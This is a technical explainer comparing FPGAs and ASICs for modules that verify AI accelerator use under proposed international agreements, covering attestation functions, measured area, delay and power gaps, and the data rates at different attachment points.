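# FPGAs versus ASICs for verifying AI compute: speed, area, power and module cost

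## What a verification module does and why an FPGA is considered for it

AI accelerators are specialized chips for training and running large AI models. Several proposed international agreements would limit what states and companies may do with these chips, and each party would need a way to check that the others comply. A verification module is a device that helps with this check by attaching to an accelerator, or to a network link between accelerators, and producing evidence about the work that passes through.

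Engineers can build the module's logic in an application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) or a field-programmable gate array (FPGA). The factory permanently fixes an ASIC's logic for one job. An FPGA's owner sets its logic after manufacture by loading a file, which both sides of an agreement can read. However, an FPGA needs more silicon, runs slower and uses more power than an ASIC that does the same work.

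Some proposals for AI agreements already include devices of this sort. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, seven of which include on-site inspectors. Four include both on-chip and off-chip verification mechanisms, and three would have someone rerun workloads that a developer has declared. Inspectors can count racks and check seals, but a rack that serves chatbot users looks much like one that trains a forbidden model, so evidence about the computing has to come from somewhere else.

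### The flexHEG proposal

*Part II* of a three-part report on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes a design with two main components. The first is a guarantee processor, a small computer that collects data about the accelerator's activity and checks it against agreed rules. When the rules hold, it issues a signed certificate, and the sensitive data never has to leave the device. The second is a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware against physical tampering. For checking past use, Petrie and Aarne think it is enough that the enclosure shows signs of any break-in. For a promise about future use, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator permanently before an attacker can get around the rules. The rules can change only if a set number of the parties sign the update.

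The guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot in the server and read the accelerator's memory from there, replace the network interface controller (which connects the accelerator to the wider data-center network), or be part of the accelerator chip. For stronger guarantees, Petrie and Aarne favor what they call an interlock, a module in the data path that everything entering or leaving the accelerator has to pass through. The alternative is a tap, which sits outside the data path and copies traffic from a link.

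Whether the module is a tap or an interlock determines what happens when it is too slow. A tap that falls behind misses traffic and leaves gaps in the record but doesn't affect the accelerators, whereas an interlock delays them. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 proposed mechanisms and noted that nobody had yet published how much performance is lost by passing all of a chip's input and output through a guarantee processor. Ansari rated on-chip metering, the category that includes flexHEG, as "requires R&D", one grade above "speculative", the lowest of four.

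### The four attestation functions

A module of this kind has four jobs, its attestation functions: hashing data, signing records, metering use and checking workloads.

Hashing reduces data of any length to a short fingerprint, which is 32 bytes long with the common hash function SHA-256. Suppose a data center sends a 50-gigabyte file to a customer. The module hashes the outgoing traffic and keeps the 32 bytes. Months later, an inspector asks what was sent, the operator hands over the file, and the inspector hashes it again. A match shows that this is the file that was sent, because changing a single bit would change the fingerprint and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one. The inspector needs no copy of the file before the inspection, which matters to a company whose model is a trade secret. Petrie and Aarne would also hash data entering the cluster and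 snapshots of accelerator memory taken at random moments.

The module signs its records so that the operator cannot make up a fingerprint afterwards. It holds a private key that never leaves the device and uses it to sign short statements, for example that a certain link carried data with a certain fingerprint between 14:00 and 15:00 on 3 March. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from that module and that nobody has changed it since. One signature can cover a lot of traffic, because the module can hash a long list of earlier hashes and sign only the result.

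Metering is the counting of operations, usually floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of AI training. This is simple on one accelerator but harder across several, where the same operations can be counted twice. In an example from Petrie and Aarne, one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and returns its own result with a recorded total of 3,000. If the first accelerator adds this to its own count, it gets 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. They propose that each module keep a separate count for every source that could have contributed to the data. The meter can still be no more accurate than its raw counts, which have to come from a source such as the accelerator's own performance counters, the programs it runs or its power draw.

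The fourth job is to check that the accelerator did the work its operator declared, by recomputing a random sample of it. Suppose an operator declares the multiplication of two matrices, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. The answer has a million entries, each the sum of 1,000 products. The module recomputes 300 entries chosen at random, which takes 300,000 multiplications instead of the billion needed for the full product. If the operator has falsified one entry in a hundred, the sample has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one false entry. A single false entry in the million would almost certainly go undetected, so the method works better against large-scale cheating.

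These functions place very different demands on the hardware. Hashing must process every byte on the link. Signing takes heavy arithmetic, but the module may need to do it only occasionally. Metering is mostly addition and record-keeping. Recomputation can be scaled down to fit the available hardware, but it then catches less. Whether an FPGA is fast enough therefore has to be assessed separately for each function.

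### How an ASIC and an FPGA compute the same thing

The difference between the two chips shows up in the smallest useful circuit, an AND gate, which outputs a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1.

To put an AND gate on an ASIC, the designer picks one from a library of standard cells, which are ready-made layouts for small circuits. The factory builds the gate from about six transistors and connects it to neighboring cells with metal wires, and neither the gate nor the wiring can be changed afterward.

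An FPGA implements logic with lookup tables (LUTs) instead of fixed AND and OR gates. A LUT is a small memory that stores the output for every possible input. *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (Kastner, Matai and Neuendorffer, 2018) gives the example of a LUT with two inputs. Two inputs have four combinations (00, 01, 10 and 11), so the table stores four bits. The inputs act as an address that selects one of these bits as the output. Storing 0, 0, 0, 1 makes the table an AND gate, and storing 0, 1, 1, 1 makes it an OR gate. Four bits can be set in 16 ways, which cover every function of two inputs. LUTs in current FPGAs have six inputs and store 64 bits each, according to *PixLUT* (2026), a paper on image recognition in FPGA logic.

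Flip-flops sit beside the lookup tables, and each holds one bit from one clock tick to the next. Manufacturers group lookup tables and flip-flops into a block and repeat it across the chip. *Model Compression and Hardware-Aware Acceleration for Deep Learning on FPGAs* (2026) describes AMD's block, which contains eight six-input lookup tables and sixteen flip-flops.

The blocks then have to be connected, and the manufacturer can't know in advance which connections a design will need. So it lays down far more wire than any one design will use, in channels between the blocks, with switches where the channels meet. The bitstream, the file that the owner loads, sets these switches as well as the lookup tables. Kastner and colleagues put the size of this configuration at over a billion bits for a large FPGA in the UltraScale family of Xilinx, now part of AMD. Kuon, Tessier and Rose explain in *FPGA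 Architecture* (2007) that most of the memory cells holding these bits steer signals through the wiring, and most of the rest fill the lookup tables. In the dominant type of FPGA, this memory is lost when the power is off, so the chip has to reload its configuration at every start.

### Where the area, delay and power go

Each configuration cell takes five or six transistors, so the four cells of the toy lookup table need 20 to 24, before any circuitry to select among them. The ASIC's gate needs about six. A six-input table needs 320 to 384 for its storage alone. This comparison somewhat overstates the FPGA's disadvantage, because one six-input table can often do the work of several gates. Wiring takes up most of the area of an FPGA's fabric, according to *Fast Algorithms for Spiking Neural Network Simulation with FPGAs* (2024), which cites a 1999 work by the FPGA researchers Vaughn Betz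 and Jonathan Rose.

An FPGA's wiring also adds delay. A signal on an ASIC travels from gate to gate along plain metal, while a signal on an FPGA also passes through a series of transistor switches. Each switch adds resistance and capacitance, which slow the signal down. The added capacitance also raises the power draw, because the chip has to charge or discharge it whenever the signal changes.

In *Pipeline-Stage—Resolved Timing Characterization of FPGA and ASIC Implementations*, Darvishi (2025) implemented the same small processor design on an FPGA and an ASIC. He divided the delay of the critical path, the slowest route through the circuit, which sets the highest clock speed, into wiring and logic. Wiring accounted for 62 to 74 percent of that delay on the FPGA and 20 to 35 percent on the ASIC. The ASIC also ran about 3.7 times faster, but that figure is a poor guide to how much programmability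 slows a chip, because Darvishi compared a 7-nanometer ASIC with an FPGA from the older 20-nanometer generation. The split between wiring and logic is more informative, though the difference in generations may affect it too.

Darvishi also ran the FPGA's design software 30 times on the same processor, changing only the random starting point for placing the logic. The top speed ranged from 472 to 510 megahertz. If a designer sizes a module from one unusually fast run, the next version of the same logic could miss its target speed.

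Engineers use "the gap" to mean the ratio of an FPGA's area, delay or power to an ASIC's. The standard measurement comes from *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (Kuon and Rose, 2007), which found that, compared with ASICs, FPGAs have on average roughly 35 times the area, three to four times the delay and 14 times the dynamic power (the power used to switch signals) for circuits made only of lookup tables and flip-flops.

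Real FPGAs also contain hard blocks, which are circuits, such as memories and multipliers, that the manufacturer builds in for one fixed function. Circuits that a designer builds from lookup tables, flip-flops and programmable wiring are called soft logic. A hard block is in effect a small ASIC inside the FPGA, so it avoids most of the penalty. Many hard blocks suit network equipment well. *Bridging the Gap* (2020), a paper on using FPGAs as network switches, lists hard blocks for Ethernet and for PCIe, the standard connection between a server and its add-in cards, both tied directly to high-speed transceivers. A verification module can therefore move data on and off the chip using little soft logic.

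Hard blocks also have drawbacks. The manufacturer decides which ones to include, and any block that a design doesn't use is wasted silicon. The bitstream contains only the settings for a hard block, not its inner circuit.

### Why consider an FPGA at all

Petrie and Aarne suggest running some or all of the guarantee logic on an FPGA because outsiders can publicly audit its configuration and its uniform structure might make physical irregularities easier to find. The owner can also switch between configurations that do the same thing with different layouts, so a saboteur at the factory cannot know which part of the chip will do which job. They list two other ways to establish trust in the hardware: an open chip design that auditors compare with scans of randomly selected chips, and several processors from different manufacturers that check one another's results.

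But data center operators have competing demands. Petrie and Aarne list 25 design goals, and the FPGA's penalty affects three of them most.

- **Small added cost.** A function that takes more silicon needs a larger FPGA, or several, for every accelerator or link under watch. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that operators would ordinarily put up with an increase of one or two percent.
- **Small added power.** The module's draw comes on top of that of the accelerators, and the cooling system has to carry the extra heat away.
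- **Little effect on the speed and latency of links.** Latency is the time a piece of data takes to get through, and an interlock adds to it for every message.

A designer can compensate for an FPGA's slower clock by making the circuit wider. If the clock runs at a quarter of the ASIC's speed, a circuit four times as wide can process four times as many bits per cycle and keep up with the same traffic. The wider circuit takes up more area, which increases cost and power use. Widening doesn't reduce latency, and it doesn't help where each step of a calculation has to wait for the result of the step before, as happens inside many hash functions.

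How much of this matters depends on where the module sits. Petrie and Aarne point out that the demands on an interlock grow the closer it is to the accelerator chip, because an accelerator exchanges far more data with its own memory than with the network. A module that cannot meet the demands at one attachment point may meet them easily at another. A designer or an inspector therefore has to determine which of the four functions an FPGA can perform at each point while keeping up with the traffic, and at what cost.

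## Choosing the right measured ratio

A designer who knows how large and fast an ASIC version of a function would be can estimate the size and speed of the FPGA version by applying a measured ratio. But published area ratios for whole circuits range from 1 to 88. Much of that spread comes from differences in which circuits were compared, how many hard blocks they used, whether the two chips came from the same manufacturing generation, and whether the ASIC was an ordinary standard-cell design or a hand-optimized one. A badly chosen ratio can therefore greatly overstate or understate how hard a module is to build.

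The best starting point is still Kuon and Rose's 2007 measurement, because they implemented many circuits as both FPGA and ASIC designs on the same process generation and explained in detail what they counted.

### How Kuon and Rose measured the gap

Kuon and Rose took their test circuits from OpenCores, a public collection of hardware designs, and from projects at the University of Toronto. They implemented each circuit on a Stratix II, an FPGA made by Altera, and again in standard cells. Both chips used 90-nanometer processes, TSMC's for the FPGA and STMicroelectronics's for the ASIC. The two chips also needed different design software, which could have turned the same source code into rather different circuits, so Kuon and Rose rejected any design whose register counts differed by more than 5 percent between the two versions.

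They measured only the core logic, not the input and output circuits. For the ASIC, they took the area of the finished core. For the FPGA, they added up the areas, supplied by Altera, of the blocks that the circuit occupied, including the wiring around each block. This ignores the unused part of the FPGA, but a buyer has to choose from a few sizes, each with a fixed mix of logic, memories and multipliers, and pay for the whole chip.

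The average ratios of FPGA to ASIC were:

| Circuit uses | Area | Delay, fastest FPGAs | Delay, slowest FPGAs | Dynamic power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft logic only | 35 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 14 |
| Soft logic and multipliers | 25 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 12 |
| Soft logic and memories | 33 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 14 |
| Soft logic, multipliers and memories | 18 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 |

The area figure of 35 is an average over circuits that ranged from 17 to 54, so an estimate for any single circuit could be off by a factor of two. Kuon and Rose counted a whole block even when a circuit used only part of it. Counting only the used part lowers the average to 32.

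They also checked another way that a number this large was plausible. In an FPGA they had modeled on the Xilinx Virtex-E, lookup tables and flip-flops took up only 3.4 percent of the area of a logic cluster and its wiring. If an ASIC needs about the same area for useful logic and none of the rest, the gap should be at least 1 divided by 0.034, or about 29.

Hard blocks narrow the area gap, as the table shows, but only if they suit the circuit. One test circuit, a decoder, needed 5-bit multiplications, while the smallest hard multiplier on the Stratix II handles 9 bits. The decoder's area gap widened when the design software used the hard multipliers.

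Most of the test circuits used few of the hard blocks available. For a Stratix II with every block in use, Kuon and Rose estimated an area gap of about 4.7. They assumed a gap of 35 for soft logic, 1 for the large memory blocks and 2 for the other hard blocks. The same calculation can be applied to other designs. Suppose a design occupies 100 units of FPGA area, with 80 for soft logic, 10 for multipliers and 10 for large memories. An ASIC would need 80/35 = 2.3 units for the logic, 10/2 = 5 for the multipliers and 10 for the memories. The total is 17.3 units, so the gap is 100/17.3, or 5.8. Soft logic takes up 80% of the FPGA area but only about 13% of the ASIC area.

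Hard blocks hardly changed the delay gap. Some circuits needed multiplications that didn't fit the multipliers' size well, and signals had to travel to the multipliers' fixed locations, so the extra wiring could cancel out the time saved.

The table has two delay columns because manufacturers test finished FPGAs and sell them in speed grades. ASIC makers don't usually sort their chips this way, so an ASIC designer has to plan for the slowest chip. Kuon and Rose therefore suggest that the slowest FPGA grade may give the fairer comparison of the two technologies. For someone buying FPGAs for a module, the relevant column is the one for the grade they are buying.

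### What the power figures cover

To compare dynamic power, Kuon and Rose ran both versions of each circuit in power-analysis software at the same clock speed, 33 megahertz, so both versions did the same amount of work in the same time. They simulated a circuit's activity when they had realistic test inputs. For the other circuits, they assumed that every wire switched at the same rate. This is less accurate, but the two methods gave similar ratios.

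The power gap for a verification module might be larger than 14. Kuon and Rose designed every ASIC for the highest possible speed, even though they then measured its power at 33 megahertz. A module on a fixed-rate link has a known target speed, so an ASIC designer could give up unneeded speed for lower power. Input and output circuits probably have a smaller gap because they are hard blocks, which would lower the overall ratio. They accounted for roughly 7 to 14 percent of an FPGA's dynamic power in earlier studies that Kuon and Rose cite.

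Static power, which a chip draws through leakage even when nothing switches, gave no usable result. For soft logic, the FPGA drew 87 times as much as the ASIC under typical conditions at 25 degrees Celsius, but only 5.4 times as much under worst-case conditions at 85 degrees. Kuon and Rose trusted neither number. The typical figure was doubtful because chip makers put most of their effort into making worst-case models accurate. The worst-case figure depended on a temperature correction, because the ASIC data were for a hotter chip. Leakage also varies a great deal between processes, so the ratio might reflect the difference between TSMC and STMicroelectronics more than the difference between an FPGA and an ASIC.

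In the study, circuits with a larger area gap tended to have a larger static power gap, with a correlation of about 0.8. A designer can expect leakage to grow with the size of the FPGA, but should take the actual number from the manufacturer's power estimator for the chip.

### When an FPGA needs 119 times the area

Kuon and Rose also give a combined area ratio of 119 for an FPGA that has to match an ASIC's throughput. If the ASIC's clock runs 3.4 times as fast, the FPGA needs 3.4 parallel copies of the circuit to process as much data. Each copy takes 35 times the area of the ASIC circuit, and 35 × 3.4 = 119. They call this a minimum because it assumes the work divides perfectly among the copies. With the slowest FPGA speed grade, the ratio is 35 × 4.6 = 161.

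This figure assumes that the ASIC runs at its maximum speed, which it wouldn't on many links. Suppose one copy of a circuit can process 100 gigabits per second on an ASIC and therefore about 29 on an FPGA.

- On a 25-gigabit link, one copy is enough on either chip, and the area gap is 35.
- On a 100-gigabit link, the ASIC still needs one copy and the FPGA needs four, because nobody can build 3.4 copies. The gap is 4 × 35 = 140.
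- On a 400-gigabit link, the ASIC needs four copies and the FPGA needs 14. The gap is 14 × 35 / 4, or about 123.

The same circuit can have an area gap of 35 on one link and 140 on another. The gap approaches 119 only when the data rate requires many copies of the circuit on both chips.

A chain of dependent steps takes 3.4 to 4.6 times as long on an FPGA as on an ASIC, however many copies of the circuit the designer adds. If the module handles many independent chains at once, running each on its own copy can recover the total throughput, but it doesn't make any single chain faster.

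The area gap matters less for chips that need so many connections around their edge that the connections, rather than the logic, set the chip's size. Kuon and Rose note that the extra logic area of an FPGA is then immaterial. A module that handles several fast links and does little processing could be such a case.

### Why the power ratio already includes the slower clock

The measured power ratio of 14 compares equal work in equal time. The FPGA needs 3.4 times as many copies only to make the work equal, so multiplying the power ratio by 3.4 as well would be a mistake.

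Suppose an ASIC circuit runs at 340 megahertz and draws 1 watt of dynamic power, and the FPGA version reaches 100 megahertz. At 100 megahertz the ASIC would draw 1/3.4 = 0.29 watts, and one FPGA copy draws 14 times that, or about 4.1 watts. Matching the ASIC's throughput takes 3.4 copies on average, which together draw 14 watts. The total is still 14 times the ASIC's power because the number of copies goes up by the same factor as the clock goes down. Multiplying 14 by 3.4 would give 48 watts, which counts the slow clock twice.

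This works only for dynamic power. Leakage doesn't fall when the clock slows, so each added copy adds leakage, as does any part of the FPGA that is powered but unused.

### Other measurements of the gap

Kuon and Rose review several earlier attempts. Zuchowski and colleagues (2002) compared a single lookup table with a single ASIC gate. They found that the ASIC had about 45 times the gate density, close to Kuon and Rose's later result, but that the lookup table had 12 to 14 times the delay and more than 500 times the dynamic power. One lookup table can replace several gates, so ratios per table exaggerate the gap for a complete circuit. Wilton and colleagues (2005) reported 88 times the area and twice the delay for one small piece of control logic.

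Compton and Hauck found an area gap of only 7.2. They implemented circuits from eight fields, including radar and image processing, on a Xilinx FPGA with hard memories and multipliers, and corrected for the FPGA's newer process. The hard blocks probably explain much of the low figure. It lies between Kuon and Rose's 18 for circuits that use both kinds of block and their estimate of 4.7 for a full device.

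*Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2014) compares FPGAs with full-custom chips, whose circuits engineers optimize by hand. Its results are easy to misuse because they don't cover standard-cell ASICs. The custom chips were four commercial processors, including Intel's Atom and Nehalem, scaled to a 65-nanometer process. The FPGA versions took 17 to 27 times the area and, for the three with a usable speed figure, had 18 to 26 times the delay. The large delay gap makes sense because full-custom designs tend to be three to eight times faster than standard-cell ones. A module's ASIC would most likely use standard cells, so a designer who applied the factor of 18 to 26 would greatly underestimate the FPGA's relative speed.

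Multiplying ratios from different studies can give very inaccurate estimates, as the area figures show. Kuon and Rose cite a finding that full-custom design packs circuits 14.5 times as densely as standard cells. Multiplying that by their own FPGA-to-standard-cell area ratio of 18, for circuits with memories and multipliers, implies that FPGAs need about 260 times the area of full-custom designs. Wong and colleagues measured a ratio of 17 to 27, so the estimate is too high by a factor of ten or so. The same method works tolerably well for delay.

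The ratios that Wong and colleagues give for individual building blocks are more useful for a module. Memories, adders and multipliers, which have dedicated circuits on an FPGA, took 2 to 7 times the area. Multiplexers (circuits that select one of many inputs) and content-addressable memories (which find an entry by what it contains) took more than 100 times the area. The ratio also depends on how a block is built. For a memory that allows four reads and two writes at once, the density gap was 12 with combined hard memory blocks and 179 with ordinary registers and lookup tables. A designer whose module exceeds the available area should look for structures with high ratios before giving up on the FPGA.

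The estimate of 4.7 relies on Kuon and Rose's assumption that large memories are as compact on an FPGA as on an ASIC. These results also cast some doubt on that assumption. Wong and colleagues found that large, well-filled FPGA memories were 2 to 5 times less dense than custom ones, partly because FPGA memories have two access ports and the custom ones had one. If the memories in the earlier 100-unit example are 3 times as large on the FPGA, the overall area gap rises from 5.8 to 9.4.

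*You Cannot Improve What You Do not Measure* (Boutros, Yazdanshenas and Betz, 2018) has the closest measurement for AI calculations. It compares three accelerator designs for image-recognition networks, each implemented on an Intel Arria 10 FPGA and as a 28-nanometer ASIC. The FPGA took 8.7 times the area on average and was 2.8 to 6.3 times slower. The part that does the main multiplications took 13 to 31 times the area, even though FPGAs have hard multipliers. Boutros and colleagues recommend more of these multipliers and better support for low-precision numbers. If the area and speed ratios multiply, as in the calculation of 119, an FPGA would need roughly 24 to 55 times the area to match the ASIC's throughput. This range is a better guide than 119 for recomputing AI workloads because the arithmetic is similar.

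### The 1:1 figure for cryptography

One published set of ratios would change the whole assessment if it were generally true. *GreenFPGA* (Sudarshan, Arora and Chhabria, 2023) presents a tool that estimates chips' lifetime carbon emissions. Its inputs include the area and power of an FPGA relative to an ASIC, and for cryptography both ratios are exactly 1. For neural networks, the FPGA has 4 times the area and 3 times the power, and for image processing 7.42 times the area and 1.25 times the power. *Evaluating Computing Platforms for Sustainability* (2026), an extended version of the paper, gives the same ratios and credits them to a 2021 work by T. Tan on trade-offs between ASIC and FPGA accelerators.

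These ratios compare the chips at equal performance, so they already include any extra hardware the FPGA needs to match the ASIC. The right comparison is therefore 119, not 35, and a ratio of 1 is remarkably low by that standard.

Sudarshan and colleagues don't derive the 1:1 result. Their general explanation for all three pairs of ratios is that the ASICs were designed to be flexible and programmable, while an FPGA can be tailored to one exact task. That could narrow the gap a good deal, because a programmable ASIC uses area for options that a given task doesn't need. Another possible reason is that the FPGA did some of the work in hard blocks, such as the encryption engines built into some FPGAs. For cryptography, both explanations are guesses, and the 1:1 figure shouldn't be used without knowing which circuits Tan compared.

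Some evidence points the other way. *Sustainable Hardware Specialization* (Dangi, Bandara and colleagues, 2024) compared dedicated circuits with a reconfigurable array at about equal performance. Across eight tasks, the dedicated circuits took between 3 and 55 percent of the array's area, with the lowest figure for AES, a standard encryption method. The comparison is imperfect because the array consists of whole 32-bit arithmetic units rather than lookup tables, and AES left more than half of it idle. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that programmability adds no overhead in cryptography.

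Sudarshan and colleagues describe their ratios as illustrative inputs that users can change. Kuon and Rose's figures are the safer assumption for a module that hashes or signs in soft logic, where the alternative is a single-purpose ASIC.

### What is known about newer chips

None of these studies measured an FPGA and an ASIC built on the same 2020s process node (a manufacturing generation, named by a length such as 7 nanometers). The GreenFPGA papers assume a 10-nanometer process in their carbon model, but Tan's ratios were not measured on 10-nanometer chips.

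The recent speed comparisons use FPGAs and ASICs from different process generations. In *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs*, Darvishi (2025) put the same test circuit on a 20-nanometer FPGA, which reached 425 megahertz, and a 7-nanometer ASIC, which reached 1.25 gigahertz, a ratio of 2.9. With the same pair of nodes, Darvishi got a ratio of about 3.7 for the small processor described earlier. Both results are close to the 2007 ratio of 3.4, but one would expect a larger ratio when the ASIC uses a so much newer process, so the agreement may be partly luck.

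There is some evidence that the delay gap changes slowly. Zuchowski and colleagues found that the delay of a lookup table relative to a gate stayed nearly constant from 250-nanometer to 90-nanometer chips. Their density and power ratios varied from node to node, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

The gap also depends on choices the FPGA's manufacturer makes. Kuon (2007) varied the architecture and transistor sizes of FPGAs in *Measuring and Navigating the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs*, the doctoral thesis behind the 2007 paper, and found that designers could trade area against speed over a range of about a factor of two in each. The 2007 ratios therefore describe one FPGA family of its time. Applying them to a chip bought today means extrapolating across almost two decades, and a careful estimate should allow a generous margin for that.

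### A procedure for picking a ratio

1. Look for a real FPGA result before using any ratio. If somebody has published an FPGA implementation of the function, or if source code exists and the designer can run it through the manufacturer's software, the outcome will be more reliable than an average with a range of 17 to 54. The ratio is then useful in the other direction, to estimate what an ASIC would save.

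2. Establish what the ASIC figure describes. For standard cells, use Kuon and Rose. For a hand-optimized processor, use Wong and colleagues. If the figure already assumes equal performance, use it as it stands.

3. Estimate the share of hard blocks. For pure soft logic, use an area gap of 35. For a design that makes some use of both memories and multipliers, use 18. If the FPGA area of each type of block is known, do the calculation from the example of 100 units, and try more than one value for the memories. Figures near 5 are realistic only for a design that fills most of the hard blocks on the chip.

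4. Decide whether the work is parallel or serial. For parallel work, divide the link's data rate by what one copy can process on each chip, round up, and multiply the number of copies by the area of each. For serial work, check first whether the FPGA is fast enough, using the delay gap for the grade to be bought. If it isn't, more area won't help.

5. Correct for the process node if the two chips differ. Wong and colleagues assume that area halves with each generation. An FPGA one generation ahead of the ASIC would then have an area gap of about 17 instead of 35. Halving is an ideal, so this correction is at the optimistic end. A difference in nodes isn't always a flaw in the comparison, because a buyer may really be choosing between a recent FPGA and an ASIC on an older, cheaper process.

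6. For dynamic power, multiply the ASIC's power at the required data rate by 14 for soft logic, or by about 7 for a design that uses both memories and multipliers. Don't multiply by the delay gap. Add the leakage of the whole FPGA from the manufacturer's estimator.

Suppose the circuit from the earlier example uses only soft logic and has to keep up with a 400-gigabit link. On a 90-nanometer ASIC, each copy takes 0.05 square millimeters and draws 0.2 watts while processing 100 gigabits per second, so four copies take 0.2 square millimeters and draw 0.8 watts. The FPGA needs 14 copies, each of 0.05 × 35 = 1.75 square millimeters, for a total of 24.5 square millimeters. Replacing the area ratio of 35 with the extremes of 17 and 54 gives a range of about 12 to 38 square millimeters. The slowest speed grade would need 19 copies and about 33 square millimeters. The FPGA's dynamic power is 14 times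 the ASIC's 0.8 watts, or about 11 watts.

An area gap of 123 matters very little here, because the function would still fill only about 3 percent of a large FPGA. Its 24.5 square millimeters would shrink to about 12 on a 65-nanometer process, and Wong and colleagues put the core of the largest Stratix III, an FPGA of that generation, at 412 square millimeters. A large ratio rules out an FPGA only if the circuit is already large on the ASIC or the module needs a great many copies of it. The 11 watts could be the bigger concern, since spare area on the FPGA does not reduce power.

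### Misquoted figures

Secondhand versions of these numbers are often wrong. In *Practical Timing Closure*, Darvishi attributes to Kuon and Rose an area gap of 5 to 15, a power gap of 5 to 14 and a delay gap of 3 to 4. None of the four measured area averages falls between 5 and 15, but the delay gap is about right, which makes the mistake harder to notice. A designer who assumed an area gap of 10, the middle of Darvishi's range, would plan for less than a third of the area the module needs in soft logic.

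Dangi and colleagues cite Kuon and Rose for an area gap of 40 in soft logic and 21 with hard blocks, and for a power gap of 9. The 40 matches a 2006 conference version of Kuon and Rose's paper. Kuon and Rose explain that they later changed the software settings to pack circuits more tightly into the FPGA's blocks, which lowered the average to 35. The 21 and the 9 presumably come from the earlier version too. The abstract of Kuon's thesis gives the same main figures as the journal paper (35, 18, 4.7, 3.4 to 4.6, and 14), so it is a quick way to check a quotation.

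## Setting the data rate the module must handle

The area gap between the FPGA and ASIC versions of a circuit changes with link speed, so a designer needs to know the data rate to size a module. That rate depends mostly on where the module attaches. The rate per accelerator is several million times lower at the edge of the data center than at the chip's own memory.

### Rates from the chip outward

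Published rates are easy to misread. Accelerator makers usually quote bytes per second and network makers bits per second, and a byte is eight bits. Accelerator makers also tend to add the two directions of a link together, while a network card sold as 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) carries 800 Gb/s in each direction simultaneously.

Petrie and Aarne give figures for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator, introduced in 2022. It exchanges about 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) with its memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. NVLink, NVIDIA's own link between accelerators, carries 900 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The PCIe bus, which connects the accelerator to the host server and the wider network, carries 128 GB/s.

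NVIDIA's newest accelerator in late 2026 is the Rubin, which comes in racks of 72. It already sells in large numbers, with revenue of $20 billion in its first big quarter, according to Shilov (2026), *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. The table compares it with the H100 and with Blackwell Ultra, the generation in between. All rates are in terabits per second (Tb/s), with both directions added together.

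| Attachment point | H100 | Blackwell Ultra | Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 24 | 64 | 154 |
| Links to other accelerators | 7.2 | 14.4 | 24 |
| Link to the host processor | 1.0 | 7.2, shared by two accelerators | 14.4, shared by two accelerators |
| Network cards, per accelerator | at most 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

The Rubin column uses NVIDIA's current specifications, and the Blackwell Ultra column uses figures from StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. The H100's network traffic can't exceed 1.0 Tb/s because it has to cross the PCIe bus.

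Rates announced at a launch can change before the product ships. In January 2026 StorageReview listed 22 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth for each Rubin GPU. NVIDIA now lists 19.2 TB/s for memory and 3 TB/s for NVLink. SemiAnalysis had expected the first shipments to have memory bandwidth near 20 TB/s, because memory suppliers were struggling to reach the speed NVIDIA wanted.

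StorageReview also lists the speed of the Rubin's network card, the ConnectX-9, as 1.6 terabytes per second. NVIDIA's manual for the card lists 800 Gb/s, the same speed NVIDIA gives for the older ConnectX-8. StorageReview probably meant terabits and counted two cards per accelerator. A designer who took the figure literally would build a module for 16 times the card's real speed.

The inner attachment points are also hard to reach physically. Baker, Kulp and colleagues point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that tapping memory or NVLink would mean replacing or modifying some of the most advanced parts of the system, that NVLink is proprietary, and that the memory shares a package with the chip. They see fewer obstacles at the network cards and switches, where specifications are more open and parts are easier to swap. However, a tap further out reveals less about what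 each accelerator is doing.

### The estimate for the data-center boundary

The data rate is lowest at the boundary between the data center and the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that hashes all traffic crossing it.

Incoming traffic usually arrives encrypted, and a server near the entrance decrypts it. The gateway sits between that server and the internal network that distributes the data to the accelerators. Outgoing traffic takes the same route in reverse. The gateway puts packet headers into a standard form, holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule. It hashes their contents and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, over a separate fiber. An optical splitter on that fiber gives the operator a copy of the traffic to check that nothing else is leaving.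 A large site would probably have many gateways, perhaps one for every few thousand accelerators.

To see whether this is feasible, Cankaya and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 H100-generation accelerators, all answering customers' questions. Each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text, such as parts of words) per second. Each token leaves in its own message, which is about 200 bytes because it also carries an identifier, a timestamp and the model's name.

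100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 GB/s, or 320 Gb/s

The total of 320 Gb/s is only 3.2 Mb/s for each accelerator, but it arrives as 200 million messages per second, or one every 5 nanoseconds. An FPGA running at 400 MHz would have two clock cycles for each message, so it would have to process many messages at once. A module that handles 320 Gb/s of large packets could still fail when the same data rate arrives in small packets.

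Cankaya and colleagues chose their assumptions to give an upper bound for this kind of traffic. They assume that every accelerator always generates text at full speed, that nothing is compressed, and that each message gets its own Ethernet frame, although a frame can hold 1,500 bytes, enough for seven messages.

Assuming one token per message inflates the estimate the most. Cankaya and colleagues suggest sending at least ten tokens per message, because an inspector could otherwise work out the text behind a hash by hashing every likely short message. If a token is about four characters long, a ten-token message is about 236 bytes. The site then sends 20 million messages per second, and the total data rate drops from 320 to about 38 Gb/s.

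Other simplifications make the estimate too low. The 200 bytes don't include packet headers. Ethernet, IP and TCP add about 78 bytes to each message, including the required gap between frames, which raises the rate on the wire from 320 Gb/s to 445 Gb/s. The site would therefore need five 100-gigabit links instead of four.

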